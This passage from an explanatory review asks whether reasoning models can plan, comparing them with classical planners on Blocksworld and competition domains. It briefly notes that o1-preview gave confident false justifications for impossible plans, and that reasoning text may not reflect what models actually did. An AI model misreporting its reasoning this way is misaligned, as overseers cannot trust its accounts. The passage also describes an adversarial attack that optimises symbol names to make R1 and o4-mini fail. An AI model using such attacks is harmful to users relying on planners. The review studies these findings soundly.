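METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a way to avoid this problem by measuring how much it costs a system to reach a fixed score. That cost is finite only if the system can reach the score. This measure would suit the comparison between o1 and the loop well, since on long Blocksworld problems they differ in both cost and the scores they can reach.

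Cheaper tokens also reduce the cost of each round of a verifier loop, so they give unaided models no particular advantage over the loop. They matter more in the comparison with Fast Downward. Someone with a few problems and a quick way to check the answers might reasonably pay a few cents per problem to avoid writing a PDDL file. That was harder to justify when each problem cost 42 cents and took a minute.

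## The case that newer models can plan, and the evidence against it

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. The Arizona State group's leaderboard gives R1's scores on the same PlanBench problems:

| Problems | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Mystery | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Randomized Mystery | 37.3% | 25.8% |
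| Long Blocksworld | 23.6% | 53.6% |

R1 solved more than twice as many long problems as o1-preview, but fewer of the problems with disguised names. This suggests that a model can get better at making long plans without getting better at handling unfamiliar names. The plain problems had also become too easy to show differences between the best models.

### A harder test against competition winners

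*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* makes the strongest case so far that language models can plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published the results in November 2025 and revised them in May 2026 to include newer models.

The test used 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's main set. Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and the validator VAL checked their plans. The classical planners were LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

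Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to the planners:

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
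| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting data on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

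These results support the word "rival" better than the claim that Gemini has overtaken planners. Its lead comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, while Scorpion Maidu is ahead in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. The three planners also have different strengths, and running all of them on every problem would have solved at least 253 problems, though with up to three times the computing time. Gemini also solved four more Transport problems after the renaming, presumably by chance, so chance may explain part of its 11-problem lead too.

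A model can beat a planner in Spanner, where a worker walks down a one-way path and has to pick up enough spanners before reaching the nuts at the end. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring everything that actions make false, so their estimates don't account for the fact that walking past a spanner loses it for good. LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 problems. Picking up every spanner on the way solves every problem, and GPT-5 and Gemini both solved all 45. Miconic also has an easy method, since the lift can serve passengers one at a time, but all three planners solved every problem there and Gemini missed nine. It may have lost track of details in the longer plans.

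The improvement over older models is much larger than any of these gaps. GPT-3.5 solved nothing and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-4.1 is a standard model, so GPT-5's lead over it probably reflects reasoning training as well as general progress.

### Dependence on names

After the renaming, GPT-4.1 no longer solved any problems, while R1 solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. According to the original renaming argument, a system working from the stated rules should do about as well whatever names are used, and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to meeting that standard.

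Gemini's intermediate text shows that it regularly recognised the renamed versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it could have drawn on what it remembered about them. But Corrêa and colleagues point out that it never identified the other four domains and still did nearly as well on them after renaming. The number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

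*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gemini's public interface returns a high-level summary of the intermediate text. The researchers could only look for signs of recognition in the text that Google makes available, so Gemini might have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it.

Random strings may also be an easier disguise than they look. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, a small open reasoning model from Alibaba, the same Blocksworld problems under 15 sets of names. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, and was lowest when the new names suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case. When the names were random strings, it recognised Blocksworld and translated the terms directly, writing about 2,000 tokens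 instead of its usual 15,000 to 20,000. However, o1-preview and R1 both did worse with random strings than with the Mystery words.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, went looking for the worst names they could find. They trained a small language model to propose them, rewarding it when a DeepSeek model failed to solve the renamed problem and when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. A second model read the failed attempts and suggested which kinds of name to try next. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The researchers then tried the names on a later version of R1 and on OpenAI's o4-mini:

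| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Adversarial names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |

The drops of "over 70%" in the abstract are the worst cases. Blocksworld scores fell by 56 and 52 percentage points, which are still severe failures on easy tasks. With feedback from a verifier and up to three attempts, R1's Blocksworld score rose back to 76%, but o4-mini's rose only to 44%.

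Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to work out what the misleading names meant. It recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once the researchers had put its translations into the problem, whereas GPT-4 had scored only 10% on Mystery problems even with a dictionary in the prompt. But R1 often failed when it had to translate the names and plan together.

Names optimised to cause failure are a poor guide to ordinary performance, but they matter if an attacker can choose the names. They also show that the choice of names affects R1 and o4-mini, unlike any classical planner. The experiment did not include GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't contradict the small loss that Corrêa and colleagues measured. Running the same attack on Gemini would be a much tougher test than using random strings.

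### Problem size

The best-known evidence that reasoning models break down on larger problems comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on four puzzles of increasing size. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle was large enough.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of failure, they wrote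 less intermediate text, although they had room for more.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, found that the Apple team had made a serious mistake by including puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short by choice, citing one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though he acknowledged running too few trials for a firm result.

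The Apple team dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi problems from a revised version, but rejected the argument that the models failed because they ran out of room for long answers. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is a good reply, because a model that only stopped early would have made no illegal moves. Lawsen himself estimated that the models had room for about 12 disks, well beyond where they failed.

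A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro supports each side on one point. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the pressure to shorten the answer, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. The model handled 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

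"Collapse" may also overstate the Hanoi results. R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. If each move had the same independent chance of being right, R1 would need to get 99.3% of moves right to complete the 255 moves for eight disks 18.2% of the time. At that rate, it would complete the 511 moves for nine disks only about 3% of the time. A small, steady error rate could therefore produce the apparent sharp drop, but it can't explain failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

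*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem of interpretation. It reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, so the solver only has to keep moving in one direction. R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B became unreliable beyond about 25 to 30 moves. The researchers mainly blame counting, because the models misjudged the corridor's length.

They then let GPT-5-mini write the problem in PDDL and hand it to a classical planner. This helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length and the planner solved the wrong problem. A corridor with no choices tests planning very little, but a model given a map still needs to read it correctly.

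None of these limits holds for every model or every kind of problem. Corrêa and colleagues collected several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for Miconic. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 problems, so the limits are higher for newer models but still exist.

### Plan quality

Corrêa and colleagues report scores only for satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts. Optimal planning requires the shortest plan. The difference is large in Blocksworld, where a simple method always finds a valid plan but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem.

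Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds shortest plans. Most of their problems ask for one new tower built from blocks in different starting towers. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and there are k goal blocks, the shortest plan has length

C = Σ 2·d(b) + 2(k − 1)

Moving each covering block to the table takes two steps, and so does placing each goal block after the first. In one 50-block problem, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

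The detailed results give these totals:

| What grows | Problems | Gemini, valid | Gemini, shortest | LAMA, valid | LAMA, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towers, their height and goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Height of towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

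(The main text puts Gemini's success rate at about 58% on the second and fourth sets, but the detailed results give 33% and 36%.)

Gemini found far more shortest plans than LAMA, including some with hundreds of steps. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with the 30 minutes Corrêa and colleagues allowed. The first three sets also don't require comparing alternatives, because uncovering each goal block and then stacking the blocks in order always gives the shortest plan. When two goal blocks share a tower, this method wastes steps, and Gemini found the shortest plan for only 10% of the problems. With either eight or ten towers, LAMA's plan was the shortest possible and Gemini's was 26 steps longer.

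These results show that Gemini can often choose an efficient recipe and carry it out accurately, but not that it can find shortest plans in general. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still hold "a decisive advantage" in optimal planning. They didn't test this, but there is good reason to believe it, because an optimal planner proves that no shorter plan exists. Gemini may produce an equally short plan without proving that it is the shortest, and outside special cases like these, the user can't check the length with a formula.

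### Does success show planning?

GPT-5 can't have remembered a 1,729-step plan for a lift problem that the researchers had just generated. Remembering whole plans no longer plausibly explains scores like these, but the models may still remember methods. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often uses the textbook method of putting every block on the table first.

A system that uses a known method can still be planning, since it has to work out which actions are possible in a new situation and keep track of what each one changes. But this differs from searching for a solution when no ready method exists. Of the eight domains, Sokoban probably tests that kind of search best, because no single method works for every map. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the Sokoban problems, a respectable score for a language model, but the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

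Bohnet and colleagues found two signs that Gemini works through its plans step by step. Its successful answers used about 47 tokens of intermediate text for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. Gemini also did almost as well when the researchers turned the towers into an abstract graph and the actions into rules for editing links, which removes more of the familiar setting than renaming does. In the graph version, it found the shortest plan for 14 of the 33 problems in the first set, compared with 16 in the Blocksworld version.

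They also cite the text Gemini wrote before its answers, but whether such text shows a model's reasoning is disputed. Kambhampati has argued since 2025 that nobody should read intermediate text as a record of reasoning. Training can favour whatever text tends to precede a right answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. o1-preview's confident but false justifications for impossible plans are a good reason for caution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled", even though such models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved a famous open research problem.

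Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded the patterns of internal activity associated with each action name while QwQ-32B worked on Mystery Blocksworld. The prompt might call picking up a block "attack" or something else. As the model wrote, its patterns for the same action under different names grew more alike, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers took patterns from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. Patterns averaged across different sets of names helped most. Even random patterns helped a little when inserted in the model's early layers, perhaps by weakening the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

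This is good evidence that QwQ-32B builds up a representation of the actions that depends less on their names, and that this representation helps it solve the problems. It is also a reason to doubt that the model only matches familiar words. But the evidence comes from one model and one domain, and it doesn't show that the intermediate text accurately describes what the model is doing. When the researchers fed QwQ's text to the base model from which Alibaba had trained it, similar patterns formed in the base model too. The text may be useful mainly because it gives the model a long context in which to adjust.

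Kambhampati could therefore be right about how to read the text even if the models do plan. The plans that passed VAL are valid either way. The claims that Gemini failed to recognise four of the renamed domains and that it traces each tower block by block are more open to doubt, because both rely partly on treating that text as an accurate account of what the model did.
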